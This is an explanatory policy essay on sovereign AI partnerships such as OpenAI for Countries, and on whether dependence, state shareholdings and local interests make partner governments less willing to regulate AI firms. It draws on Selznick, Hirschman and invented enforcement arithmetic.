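# Sovereign AI partnerships and whether they co-opt foreign governments

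## What the partnerships are, and what power a foreign government has over an AI firm

A sovereign AI partnership is an agreement in which an AI firm supplies a foreign government or state-controlled body with computing power, AI models, training or investment in the name of national AI capacity. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has signed the best-known ones since 2025, with partners as different as Estonia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Several of its competitors and suppliers have made similar deals. These governments are also among the few bodies that could restrain such a firm against its will, because they can regulate it, shut it out of a market, or refuse it money, land and electricity. Does signing one of these deals make a government less able, or less willing, to restrain the firm?

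Taken literally, sovereign AI is AI that a state can develop, run or govern under its own control. Sellers use the term more loosely, for anything from local data storage to a fully domestic supply chain. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, did much to popularize the term, telling a Paris conference in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own. Such sales now reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an earlier essay from the same institute, distinguishes hard sovereignty, in which every component is domestic, from soft sovereignty, in which the state keeps some strategic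 control and regulatory leverage over what it buys abroad. Hardly any country can afford the hard version, and the partnerships mostly sell the soft one. The essay warns that soft sovereignty may give a false sense of security, since the vendors keep leverage of their own.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched its programme for governments on 7 May 2025. It was an offshoot of Stargate, its joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, which aimed to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's global policy, said the idea came from the AI Action Summit in Paris earlier that year, where several countries had shown interest in their own Stargate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*.

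In its launch post, OpenAI (2025) promised to help build data centres inside the partner country, which would keep the country's data within its borders. It would provide citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for use in health care, education and public services. It would also keep improving the security and safety controls around its models, and invest alongside local capital in a national start-up fund. The company aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase, all in coordination with the US government.

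Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* reported at the time that partner countries would share the cost of the local projects, on terms that varied with what each country already had. They would also invest in expanding Stargate beyond their own borders, which OpenAI presented as a way of keeping the United States ahead in AI. Of all the terms, this investment bears most directly on whether a government can still act as a check on OpenAI. A government that has put money into Stargate, rather than only paying to use ChatGPT, gains when OpenAI grows and loses when anyone, including its own regulators, holds OpenAI back.

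The launch terms are a poor guide to any particular deal, though. When Chile joined in November 2026, it signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of intended cooperation, that did not commit it to invest or buy anything, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*. In Singapore, the promised money comes from OpenAI, which committed more than S$300 million, according to *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), a press release from the digital ministry, MDDI. A country short of capital can also offer something other than money. Iceland traded high-quality Icelandic-language data for access, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

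### Four kinds of deal

Most of what OpenAI has agreed with governments falls into four kinds, and one country can have several of them at once.

Data centres are the most expensive kind of partnership. The first was a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced together with Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI does not necessarily own the data centres. In the UAE and Norway, it planned to work with other companies that would build them and to become the first customer, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

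Other deals supply models for public services or to the general public. In May 2026, Malta agreed to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, and OpenAI ties that access to a locally designed course in using AI. Education deals are narrower. Estonia is putting ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, into secondary schools nationwide.

State investment is the rarest kind of partnership and involves the largest sums per deal. MGX, for example, is a founding partner of Stargate and also bought a stake in OpenAI itself during the company's October 2024 funding round.

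These partnerships give governments access to OpenAI's models, adapted to local needs and often served from local machines, but not a frontier model they own. OpenAI's leading models are proprietary, and the company has said it is not trying to help countries own models of their own. It keeps control of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it.

RTÉ reported in January 2026 that eleven countries had deals. In June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues found public information on 18 initiatives. About half involved Stargate, six were for education only, and one, in Australia, was an investment in computing outside Stargate. The two totals can't be compared directly to measure growth, because one counts countries and the other counts initiatives. The Stanford survey also counted an initiative only if the partner had explicitly joined OpenAI for Countries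 or its European or educational branch, so it omits ordinary government contracts that nobody labelled as sovereign.

Chile has since joined. Abu Dhabi, already a partner, signed four more agreements in November 2026, on government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. But OpenAI paused its British data-centre project in April 2026 and has stepped back from the one in Norway. Counting announcements therefore overstates what exists, and by mid-2026 the national Stargates, the flagship kind of deal, were in the most trouble.

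OpenAI's competitors and suppliers have their own versions:

- Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, signed an MoU with Singapore in October 2026. It pledged technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models for safety and security, as Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. This is an unusual deal, since it could leave the government knowing more about the firm's models than it did before.
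- Google and Microsoft sell "sovereign" clouds, in which a local company may run the American firm's technology under local law. In France, S3NS does this with Google's and Bleu with Microsoft's.
- Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete data centres built around its chips. Meinhardt and colleagues traced them to 25 countries.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a plan with El Salvador in December 2025 to bring its chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in public schools. A month earlier it had announced a large data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns.
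- Mistral, the French model developer, announced a data-centre campus near Paris in May 2025 together with Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX.

### How a foreign government can restrain an AI firm

Only the US government or the firm itself can halt a training run in Texas. Foreign governments can make certain conduct less attractive to the firm in about six ways, each of which works only under some conditions.

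- A government can regulate the firm and fine it for breaches. For this it needs a law that reaches a company based abroad, officials who understand the models, and information from inside the firm. A partnership does not by itself provide the information: OpenAI's partners cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems, Meinhardt and colleagues point out. The fine also has to be big enough for the firm to notice. The European Union's AI Act allows penalties of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for makers of general-purpose models, and it gives the power to impose them to the European Commission. Estonia, Greece and Malta are all EU members, so in their case the ministry that signs with OpenAI is not the body that would fine it.
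- It can shut the firm out of its market. Italy's data protection authority did this to ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after it had changed its privacy notices and added an age check. Exclusion needs a market that the firm would miss, and a public and a business sector that will put up with losing the product.
- It can refuse to buy. This matters if the state is a large customer and a second supplier can do the job. It matters less once ministries have built their services around one firm's model.
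- It can withhold capital. The firm has to need the money and be unable to raise it elsewhere on similar terms, which is true of very few investors. Stargate's budget gives some idea of the size of cheque that counts.
- It can refuse land, planning permission or a grid connection. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now runs OpenAI for Countries, has told Canadians that they have the energy and the land for data centres, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*. That is a source of strength for Canada for as long as comparable sites are scarce. If they are plentiful, the firm builds somewhere else.
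- It can act together with other states. Small countries gain the most from this, because a common rule turns several minor markets into one that matters. But they have to agree on the rule first, and then none of them can be tempted away by a better offer. The EU has standing machinery for this. Most partner countries outside Europe have nothing comparable for AI.

Firms do respond to some of these threats. Meinhardt and colleagues note that European policymakers have become more willing to replace American cloud services with European ones, and that the American providers have expanded their sovereign versions to keep their place in the market, even though these cost more and are harder to run. This is decent evidence that the prospect of losing a market changes what a large firm sells. It is weaker evidence that the same prospect would change the things that worry people most in frontier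 AI, such as how a company tests a dangerous model before release, because a firm can move data to Frankfurt without changing its research plans.

The conditions in the list concern whether a government can restrain an AI firm and whether it wants to. A regulator without technical staff lacks the ability. A finance minister who has just opened a data centre with the firm's chief executive may have all the legal powers needed but not want to use them. Dependence on a supplier weakens both ability and will, because it makes restraint harder and so less attractive, while a financial interest mainly weakens the will.

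### Co-optation

Co-optation is the usual word for disarming a possible opponent by bringing it in. The sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the classic account, defines it as absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence". The book studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that Congress set up in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor river basin in the American South. The agency was new and had powerful potential enemies. It handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the better-off farmers and their lobby, the Farm Bureau.

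Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, the organisation shares the public signs of responsibility, or the administrative work, but keeps control of decisions. In informal co-optation, it gives real influence to people who have the power to hurt it, usually without saying so. The Tennessee case was largely informal. The agency won local defenders, but the colleges and their allies shaped its agricultural policy to serve their own interests and drew it into conflicts with other New Deal agencies that served poorer farmers.

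The concept fits AI partnerships only loosely. Selznick's outsiders joined the organisation and helped to steer it, but nothing in Chile's MoU gives its science ministry a say in how OpenAI develops or releases models. A joint team will set goals only for the Chilean project. If this is co-optation, it is closer to the formal kind. A state fund that supplies billions of dollars of capital is closer to the Tennessee colleges, because the firm may have to listen to it. In current debate, co-optation has a broader meaning than Selznick's. It means weakening a possible opponent by giving it a part, or an interest, in the thing it might oppose. This can happen without anyone intending it. OpenAI may want customers and sites, and a minister may want jobs and publicity, but the partnership can still make the government more hesitant to act against the firm.

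The Tennessee case also shows that co-opting an outside group can change the organisation that does it. A firm that takes in a government as a partner may give that government power over the firm.

### Dependence, stake and restraint

Critics of the deals tend to treat three separate claims as one. The first is that the government now depends on the firm, meaning that it would lose much more than the firm would if the supply ended. The second is that the government has a stake in the firm's success, through shares, revenue, jobs or political credit. The third is that the government restrains the firm less than it otherwise would have. Only the third means that a check on the firm has been lost. Dependence or a stake may cause that loss, but either can exist without it.

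Reliance on an AI firm and ownership of a stake in it can exist separately. Estonia's schools could come to rely on ChatGPT Edu while the Estonian state owns no part of OpenAI. MGX could hold a large stake in a firm whose products Abu Dhabi could replace within months.

The Stanford survey is good evidence of dependence. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the big American offerings "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them, and that partner countries would have no viable way out if OpenAI became the only gateway to frontier AI. The finding is somewhat more credible because it is unwelcome to Stanford HAI's own donors, who include Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and because one of the four authors is a consultant to Google. But the survey covers what firms sell, not how governments later treated those firms, so it cannot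 show that any government became more lenient. If anything, it hints at the opposite, because the sovereign offerings are especially common in Europe, where policymakers also talk most seriously about dropping American clouds, though replacing a cloud provider is harder than talking about it.

To show that a deal has weakened a government's check on an AI firm, one has to compare what the government did with what it would have done without the deal. That baseline varies widely between partners. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberty, classes the UAE as "not free", and it is hard to say how much restraint on OpenAI anyone should have expected from Abu Dhabi. Chile had its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, before it signed anything, and its MoU doesn't oblige it to buy anything. If Chile later passed a weak AI law, the deal would be only one possible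 explanation, and probably not the first to consider. Governments that already like AI companies are also the most likely to sign with them, so partners might regulate more gently than other countries even if the agreements had no effect.

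## The argument that the deals turn possible checks into stakeholders

Critics of the partnerships fear that governments will gradually acquire a stake in an AI firm's success through legitimate decisions. They rarely allege bribery or blackmail. A government signs because it wants better services, jobs and a place in the AI economy. A few years later, its ministries run on the firm's models, its investment fund owns shares in the firm, its main telecom operator earns money from the data centre, and a minister is campaigning on having brought the data centre to the country. If a regulator then finds that the firm has broken a rule, almost everyone in the cabinet would lose something if the regulator went ahead, even without any threat from the firm.

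Different critics make different parts of this argument. Meinhardt and colleagues focus on dependence, describing a "sovereignty paradox" in which American offerings promise countries control of their own AI while deepening their reliance on American companies. They think packages that cover every layer, from chips to applications, may increase this reliance most. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's products would have to rewrite much of its code to move to AMD or Intel. A national Stargate is likely to run only OpenAI's models, so the government would have a data centre on its own soil but no other models to run in it.

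The same survey credits the deals with keeping government records in the country and giving some local developers their first proper access to AI chips after years "at the back of the line". The co-optation argument depends on these benefits being real, since no government would be lenient with a firm for fear of losing something worthless.

### Hirschman and the unspoken threat

The theory behind the argument comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who examined how a state could turn ordinary trade into political power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both sides gain from trade, and either can stop it. If a stoppage would hurt one side far more than the other, the less exposed side has power over its partner. Hirschman called this the influence effect. Its strength depends on how much the smaller country gains from the trade, how long and painful it would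 be for that country to find other buyers and suppliers, and how powerful its domestic groups that depend on the trade are.

His main case was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany was short of foreign currency, so it settled much of this trade through bilateral accounts. When Bulgaria sold tobacco to Germany, it received a credit in marks that it could spend only on German goods. Germany bought heavily and often paid more than the world price, which gave Bulgarian exporters a strong reason to want the arrangement to continue. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so Germany could have ended the trade with little harm to itself.

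German officials did not have to point this out to officials in Sofia, who could read the trade figures too. A government that knows what it stands to lose will avoid giving offence before anyone asks it to. This is Hirschman's most important lesson for critics of the AI deals, but it also makes their argument hard to test. If the influence works perfectly, a regulator never opens a case, and no threat, quarrel or document exists to show why. The regulator would also have opened no case if the firm had done nothing wrong.

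Later research has qualified the German case. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that trade policy alone had little effect. South-eastern Europe had come to depend on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the adjusted figures look much like those of 1913. Hirschman's own index of how far a country's trade leaned towards small partners was already higher for Germany's exports in 1925, eight years before Hitler took power, than for Britain's or France's (158, against 114 and 93).

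Ritschl tested whether Germany exploited its neighbours, not whether it had influence over them. His work therefore does not rule out influence through dependence, but dependence can arise without anyone designing it, and a deal signed after the dependence began did not create it. *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* makes a similar point about the present. The Trump administration uses tariffs and export controls to extract concessions, but it inherited the large market and technological lead that make this possible.

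The parallel with AI firms is also imperfect because Nazi Germany was willing to pay for political influence, whereas OpenAI needs revenue. If OpenAI cut off one education ministry in a dispute over a fine, other education ministries would start looking for a second supplier.

### Four routes from partner to stakeholder

A government may come to fear losing a service it has built its work around. Suppose a tax office starts with a chatbot that answers simple questions. The chatbot works, so the office connects it to tax records, rewrites procedures around it and stops replacing phone staff who leave. After three years, the old way of working no longer exists. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay, who co-wrote the Stanford survey, compares the problem to changing cable companies and asks readers to imagine changing the cloud provider that runs a whole country's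 AI. This route depends on how much officials believe switching would cost, even if the actual cost is different.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax, content moderation or other rules. The warning is hypothetical, but a supplier also has many milder options. It can release a new model there six months late, let the local-language version fall behind, or unilaterally pause a project, as OpenAI did with its British data centre. An official who has seen such a pause in another country could be nervous about annoying the supplier even without thinking the pause was a punishment.

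Investment gives a government a more direct stake. If a state fund owns part of the firm, whatever lowers the firm's value also lowers the fund's. The finance ministry then has a reason to ask the regulator what regulation will cost and to take part in the discussion. Investment can also secure access to the service. An essay on middle powers from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that these countries invest billions or even trillions of dollars in leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access. A government that did so would have a large investment in the same firm that provided a service it cared about a great deal, though such investment is still rare.

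The deals also create income for domestic groups, the third of Hirschman's factors. Telecom operators are the clearest case. Meinhardt and colleagues describe them as Nvidia's natural partners abroad because they already own data centres and networks that can house the chips. Ooredoo in Qatar, Telconet in Ecuador and Deutsche Telekom in Germany all have such projects. Indonesia's second-largest operator plans to spend about $5 billion to expand its AI server capacity 25-fold by 2028. According to Quartz, it can't do so without Nvidia's chips and American cloud partners.

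Once such a company has borrowed and built, a rule that drives the supplier away would leave it with debt and empty data halls. Building contractors, start-ups that depend on free computing credits and universities with subsidised licences are in a similar position on a smaller scale. These groups may be right that a new rule would harm them. When they object, the government hears from local employers and professors, who carry more weight than a foreign supplier's lobbyist.

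The deals can also create local pressure for strict enforcement. A deal with OpenAI or Microsoft takes business from local cloud companies and model developers, which gives them a strong reason to press for it. Whether the deal softens a government therefore depends on which local companies are bigger and better connected, and the telecom operator that gains from the deal is usually ahead on both.

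Finally, individual politicians take credit for these deals. A minister who has announced a national AI partnership at a summit can't easily support an investigation of the partner without admitting to poor judgement. Calling the product "sovereign" AI also helps the minister present a purchase from a foreign company as an act of independence.

In *Sovereignty-as-a-service*, Grohmann and Costa Barbosa (2025) studied this use of the word by analysing the websites, blog posts and product descriptions with which Amazon, Microsoft and Google launched their digital sovereignty programmes in 2022 and 2023. Amazon defined digital sovereignty as control over digital assets. Microsoft offered governments extra policy and auditing controls on its ordinary cloud. Google built an online tool that asks customers about their sovereignty needs and then produces a report recommending Google products. Grohmann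 and Costa Barbosa argue that all three companies turn sovereignty from something a political community exercises over technology companies into a service that those companies supply on their own terms.

They call this discursive capture. They argue that states that buy sovereign clouds can go on talking about sovereignty without achieving it, and that the pressure for real regulation weakens as the firms take over the agenda. Their example is Brazil, where President Lula's government champions digital sovereignty while buying "sovereign" cloud services from Amazon. Brazil's case is more mixed, though. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil is Learning Achieving Tech Sovereignty is Easier Said Than Done*, the country has also tested a sovereign cloud with Microsoft, and 11 federal departments were in talks to move their data there, but public Brazilian companies develop the software and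 the American firms supply the hardware.

Jang (2025), in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, examined all 485 articles in the Nexis Uni news database that contained the phrase "sovereign AI", published from February 2023 to 19 April 2025. Governments presented sovereign AI as essential to national competitiveness, while the chips, software and licences stayed under American control. Jang found that this dependence was largely absent from the public discussion. If voters have not heard that their country depends on the firm, a minister risks little by deepening the dependence and still gets credit for the announcement.

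Other critics make similar arguments. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares sovereign AI with twentieth-century oil concessions and warns that private providers may end up defining sovereignty for themselves. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Grohmann traces the concept to the anti-imperialist economics of the 1970s, which was about power and dependence, and complains that the current debate often sidesteps both. Firms have a similar political shield in the United States. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the idea of an AI arms race lets them present calls for accountability as harmful to the national interest and helps make them too strategically important to fail. A firm that has become part of another country's national AI strategy could enjoy some of the same protection there.

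All this is good evidence about language but poor evidence about enforcement, because neither Grohmann and Costa Barbosa nor Jang compared the rules that governments passed or the cases they opened before and after a deal. Grohmann and Costa Barbosa also say that they did not set out to analyse how governments buy these services. Their account begins with firms responding to regulatory pressure in Europe, and one would need to measure whether that pressure then weakened.

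### A rule for when a government enforces

The argument becomes easier to examine if one writes down the choice that a government faces. Suppose that it acts in its own interest and can put a value on each outcome. It then enforces a rule against the firm when

gain from enforcing > (chance of withdrawal × loss from withdrawal) + (its share of the firm × fall in the firm's value).

The chance of withdrawal here means the increase caused by enforcement, since a firm might leave anyway. Domestic groups and political credit don't have separate terms because both are counted in the loss from withdrawal. That loss includes the telecom operator's lost income, and a minister who would be embarrassed by the firm's departure will treat the loss as larger than its cash value.

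Suppose a government would gain $100 million, through a fine or avoided harm, by enforcing a rule against an AI firm (all figures here are invented). There is a 10% chance that the firm would respond by withdrawing a service worth $400 million to the country, an expected cost of $40 million. The state also owns 0.5% of the firm, which is worth $800 billion. Enforcement would lower the firm's value by 1%, or $8 billion, costing the state another $40 million. The total cost of $80 million is less than the gain, so the government enforces the rule.

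If the ministries spend a few more years building on the service, until losing it would cost $800 million, the expected loss doubles to $80 million and the total rises to $120 million. The government now leaves the firm alone, even though the law and the evidence of wrongdoing have not changed.

| Loss if the service goes | State's share of the firm | Expected loss of service | Loss on shares | Total cost | Enforces for a gain of $100m? |
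|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400m | 0.5% | $40m | $40m | $80m | Yes |
| $800m | 0.5% | $80m | $40m | $120m | No |
| $800m | None | $80m | None | $80m | Yes |
| $400m | 1% | $40m | $80m | $120m | No |

The two losses together deter the government from enforcing. It would still enforce if it had the larger dependence and no shares, or the original dependence and the original stake. This is a reason to worry more about countries that host, buy and invest all at once than about a country with a single schools contract.

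The shares matter less than they may seem to, though. If a state owns 0.5% of a firm and fines it $100 million, and the firm's value falls by the same amount, the state collects $100 million and loses $500,000 on its holding. In the earlier example, the firm's value falls by 80 times what the government gains. That could happen if investors expected other countries to copy the decision, or if the rule slowed the firm's main business, but it would not happen with a routine privacy fine. A stake is therefore most likely to discourage rare, far-reaching interventions, which are the ones that people who worry about frontier AI care about.

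The government's gain from acting is the hardest term to estimate. If a firm endangers the whole world, most of the benefit of stopping it goes to people in other countries, while the government that acts bears the whole burden. Even a government that owns no shares in the firm and depends little on it might therefore leave the job to another government. The usual remedy is for several governments to act together.

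### What one dropout does to joint action

Five hypothetical countries are each worth $2 billion a year in profit to an AI firm, and they want the firm to accept a safety rule that would cost it $9 billion a year. (These numbers are also invented.) Together they can threaten the firm with the loss of $10 billion a year, so it complies. If one of them then signs a generous partnership and stops supporting the rule, the other four can threaten only $8 billion, which is less than the rule costs, so the firm no longer has a financial reason to comply.

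If the group decides by unanimity, one government can block the rule. The firm therefore needs to win over only one, and it can choose whichever is easiest to win over, however small.

If the group decides by majority and its decisions bind everyone, the other four pass the rule over the partner's objection. The firm still risks losing all five markets, so it still complies. To block the rule, it would have to win over three governments, which would cost much more than winning over one.

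But many international groups can't bind a member that votes no, so a majority vote doesn't protect them from a dropout. The majority can adopt the rule, but it covers only four markets, together worth $8 billion, and the firm would rather give those up than pay $9 billion.

One government's departure can also cause others. With fewer countries in the group, the firm loses less by withdrawing, so each remaining government has to expect a higher chance that the firm will withdraw. The government in the earlier example was willing to enforce at a cost of $80 million. If its chance of losing its $400 million service rises from 10% to 20%, its total cost becomes $120 million, and it drops out as well, even though its own deal hasn't changed.

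In the EU, tax measures and foreign-policy sanctions generally need the approval of every member state. Most other laws need 55% of the members, representing 65% of the population, and blocking one normally takes at least four states. Estonia, Greece and Malta, which have partnerships with OpenAI, together have under 3% of the EU's population, so they could not block a new AI law on their own, though any one of them could veto a tax on AI firms. The Commission can fine model makers under the AI Act without a vote of the member states.

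A government may also never join the coalition. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes a strategy of alignment in which a middle power commits fully to the American or the Chinese AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, better terms and lower costs. States that choose this strategy do not seek alliances with other middle powers that would give them collective leverage. The institute considers alignment the most strategically coherent path for many middle powers. That may well be right for a single country, but when a group of countries all choose alignment, the group ends up with no leverage.

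The same problem affects plans to build an alternative supplier. Reed reports that Anton Leicht, who writes about middle powers and AI, wants allied democracies to develop their own frontier models, at a cost of something like $500 billion over four years. A government that already has good access to ChatGPT on favourable terms has less reason to contribute its share, and each country that stays out leaves the others with more to pay.

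### How much the check was worth

A deal can remove a foreign government's check on power only to the extent that the check existed before. Writers who worry about a few people or companies gaining extreme power through AI generally do not rank foreign governments high among the safeguards.

Leicht comes closest in *The Awareness Gap*, where he argues that large parts of the world outside the great powers have leverage because their regulation could slow the spread of AI and the revenue from it. The great powers' domestic markets might still be enough to sustain further progress, but investors would be less ambitious than if they expected AI to transform the whole world economy. Desperate states might also sanction AI labs or sabotage data centres. So the pressure he describes mainly affects investment, and it requires many countries to act at once.

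Forethought also suggests that middle powers could help restrain AI. They could demand a pause or a slowdown, and might press the United States and China to stop reckless development. In the essay, this pressure is directed at the two governments more than at the firms. Much of it would depend on the chips and chip-making equipment that a few middle powers supply, and Chile and Malta supply neither.

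Other accounts give foreign governments a smaller or different role. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* discusses a company that "outgrows the world" by becoming richer than everyone else combined. Existing institutions might then survive but be unable to carry out decisions the company disliked. It also describes governments that draw most of their revenue from AI companies and mainly serve those companies' interests, an extreme form of the stakeholder problem. Yet it also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more actors have the power to run AI systems. OpenAI for Countries sells something that looks very similar, although the effect depends on who controls the machines and the models on them.

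Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* describes a scenario in which police forces and armies rely entirely on one leading firm's AI. It proposes requiring firms to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party verifying both. It does not mention foreign governments as a safeguard.

### The premises

The deals turn possible checks into stakeholders only if several things are true, and critics have argued for some much more than others.

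The first route requires that the government lose more from a break than the firm does, which is open to serious doubt. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that AI labs will struggle to lock in customers, unlike earlier software companies, most of which relied on network effects for their profits. According to ORF Middle East, Chinese models with downloadable weights are already good enough for most business tasks, at a fraction of the price. If a ministry can replace its supplier in a few months, it loses little from a break and the first route hardly exists.

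Officials must also believe that enforcement makes withdrawal more likely. Forethought draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because a company loses more by cutting off a country that uses more frontier AI. As a government comes to rely on a service, it would lose more from withdrawal, but withdrawal may also become less likely, and the rule depends on the product of the loss and its probability. In the invented example, the government whose dependence had doubled would go back to enforcing if the chance of withdrawal fell from 10% to 7%. There is less reason to expect such a fall for a small country that brings in little revenue.

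The argument counts against a partnership only to the extent that the deal itself adds to a country's dependence or stake. Estonian pupils and Maltese office workers would use ChatGPT even without an agreement between their governments and OpenAI, and ministries buy foreign software all the time. The case is clearer for state shareholdings, telecom operators' new data centres and ministers' reputations, because these stakes would be much smaller without a deal.

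The argument also assumes that governments will fail to protect themselves. Eichengreen points out that countries subject to the influence effect tend to reduce their exposure. Italy, for example, left China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure lending and investment, in 2023 because it was uneasy about depending on Chinese money. A government that sees the danger when it signs can keep a second supplier or insist on being able to move its data. Jang finds that public discussion largely leaves out dependence, which is a reason to doubt that many governments will take these steps, although negotiators may know more than newspapers report.

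Last, the rule holds only if the people who decide on enforcement care about what the government would lose by it. The digital ministry signs the deal, a wealth fund holds any shares, and a data protection authority or a court may decide on enforcement, but the rule treats them all as a single actor. An independent regulator need not care about the fund's portfolio or the minister's reputation. Where the same few people run the fund, the ministry and the regulator, whoever decides on enforcement will take both into account.

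## The argument that partner countries gain more than they give up

Most governments that sign with OpenAI could not build an equivalent model themselves. The United States and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, and most states will never be able to build or sustain frontier AI alone. Supporters of the partnerships conclude that a country that turns one down does not become independent, but gets similar technology later, on worse terms or in a poorer local version. The institute argues that this also reduces sovereignty, because countries that fail to adopt AI become less competitive and eventually lose some control over their own affairs to those that do.

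Partners make a similar case. Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati AI company G42, told an audience in Malaysia that countries would have to be inventive about autonomy, for example by using open-source models in government services when other options cost too much. "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," he said (Fortune, 2025). Greece's development minister, Takis Theodorikakos, expects his country's deal to make the economy more competitive and productive. His endorsement appears in OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the company's main attempt to show with data what countries stand to gain.

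Ministries and the public can use ChatGPT without a partnership. By OpenAI's count, more than 3.5 million people in the UAE and more than 20 million in Britain already use it. A partner country therefore gains only what the partnership adds to an ordinary purchase: local servers, adaptation to the country, training, or cheaper licences.

### The capability overhang

OpenAI argues that access alone achieves little. It defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. To measure this gap, the company analysed anonymised ChatGPT records, mainly from subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, who all have the same reasoning models and tools. It counted reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Harder questions usually take more of these tokens, and OpenAI called the resulting measure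 "thinking capabilities".

A power user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Power users used almost three times as many per message, and the rest of the gap came from sending more messages. Across the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, people in leading countries used three times as many as people in lagging ones. The gap was widest for coding. Users in Singapore sent over three times as many coding messages as users in a typical country, whereas the leading countries were only 46% ahead for information and creative media. Even among active users whose employers pay for the business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

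In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026) built the sales case on these numbers. He warned that a few countries will pull further ahead while others "risk falling behind in ways that will be difficult to reverse". As a remedy, he proposed expanding OpenAI for Countries with new programmes in education, health, skills, cybersecurity and disaster response.

The sevenfold gap is weak support for that. Heavy users of almost any product use far more of it than the median user, so the gap doesn't show that the median user would benefit from using more. A token count measures how much of the supplier's product people consume, not how much they benefit. Osborne writes that the differences already produce real productivity gains, but the report's evidence is a survey, also by OpenAI, of 9,000 workers at almost 100 organisations. Workers who used more advanced features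 reported saving more time, but perhaps their jobs were simply easier to automate. Some outside evidence does indicate that AI raises output. In its economic blueprint for the EU, OpenAI (2026) cites a European Investment Bank finding of about 4% higher labour productivity. That is a reason to adopt AI from any supplier, with or without a government agreement.

In the comparison between countries, Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of thinking capabilities, but OpenAI did not list any of them as partner countries in the same report. OpenAI concedes that its sample may be skewed, because $20 a month is a larger share of income in a poor country and the people who pay it there may be unusually keen. Either this skew explains the ranking, in which case the threefold gap is weak evidence about whole countries, or three countries reached the top without a partnership.

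OpenAI also argues that its figures understate the overhang, since they mostly leave out its most advanced customers. That may be true of the gap between the best and the typical user, but it doesn't strengthen the comparison between countries. The data do show that people with identical subscriptions use them very differently. This supports teaching people to use AI, which is about the cheapest thing a partnership can include and creates much less dependence than a data centre or an investment in Stargate.

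### What a country can change in its version of ChatGPT

Adaptation to local needs is easier to defend as a benefit of partnership, because an ordinary customer can't get a national version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which sets out its localisation policy, reports that governments say they want to build AI with the company, not just receive a translated product. A partner can have the model speak in local languages and accents, follow local law and reflect local norms. In Estonia, OpenAI is piloting a version for students that draws on the national curriculum and local teaching methods.

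The limits come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) sorted instructions into levels of authority, from root rules that nobody can override to guidelines that context can override. For example, a user can override a guideline against swearing by asking the model to talk like a pirate. In ChatGPT, localisation may override only guidelines. It can change the tone of an answer about a disputed border but not the substance or the balance of the facts. Every deployment must also respect red lines, including bans on using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life.

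OpenAI makes an exception when local law requires it to leave something out. In those cases, the company promises to tell the user in each response what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information itself.

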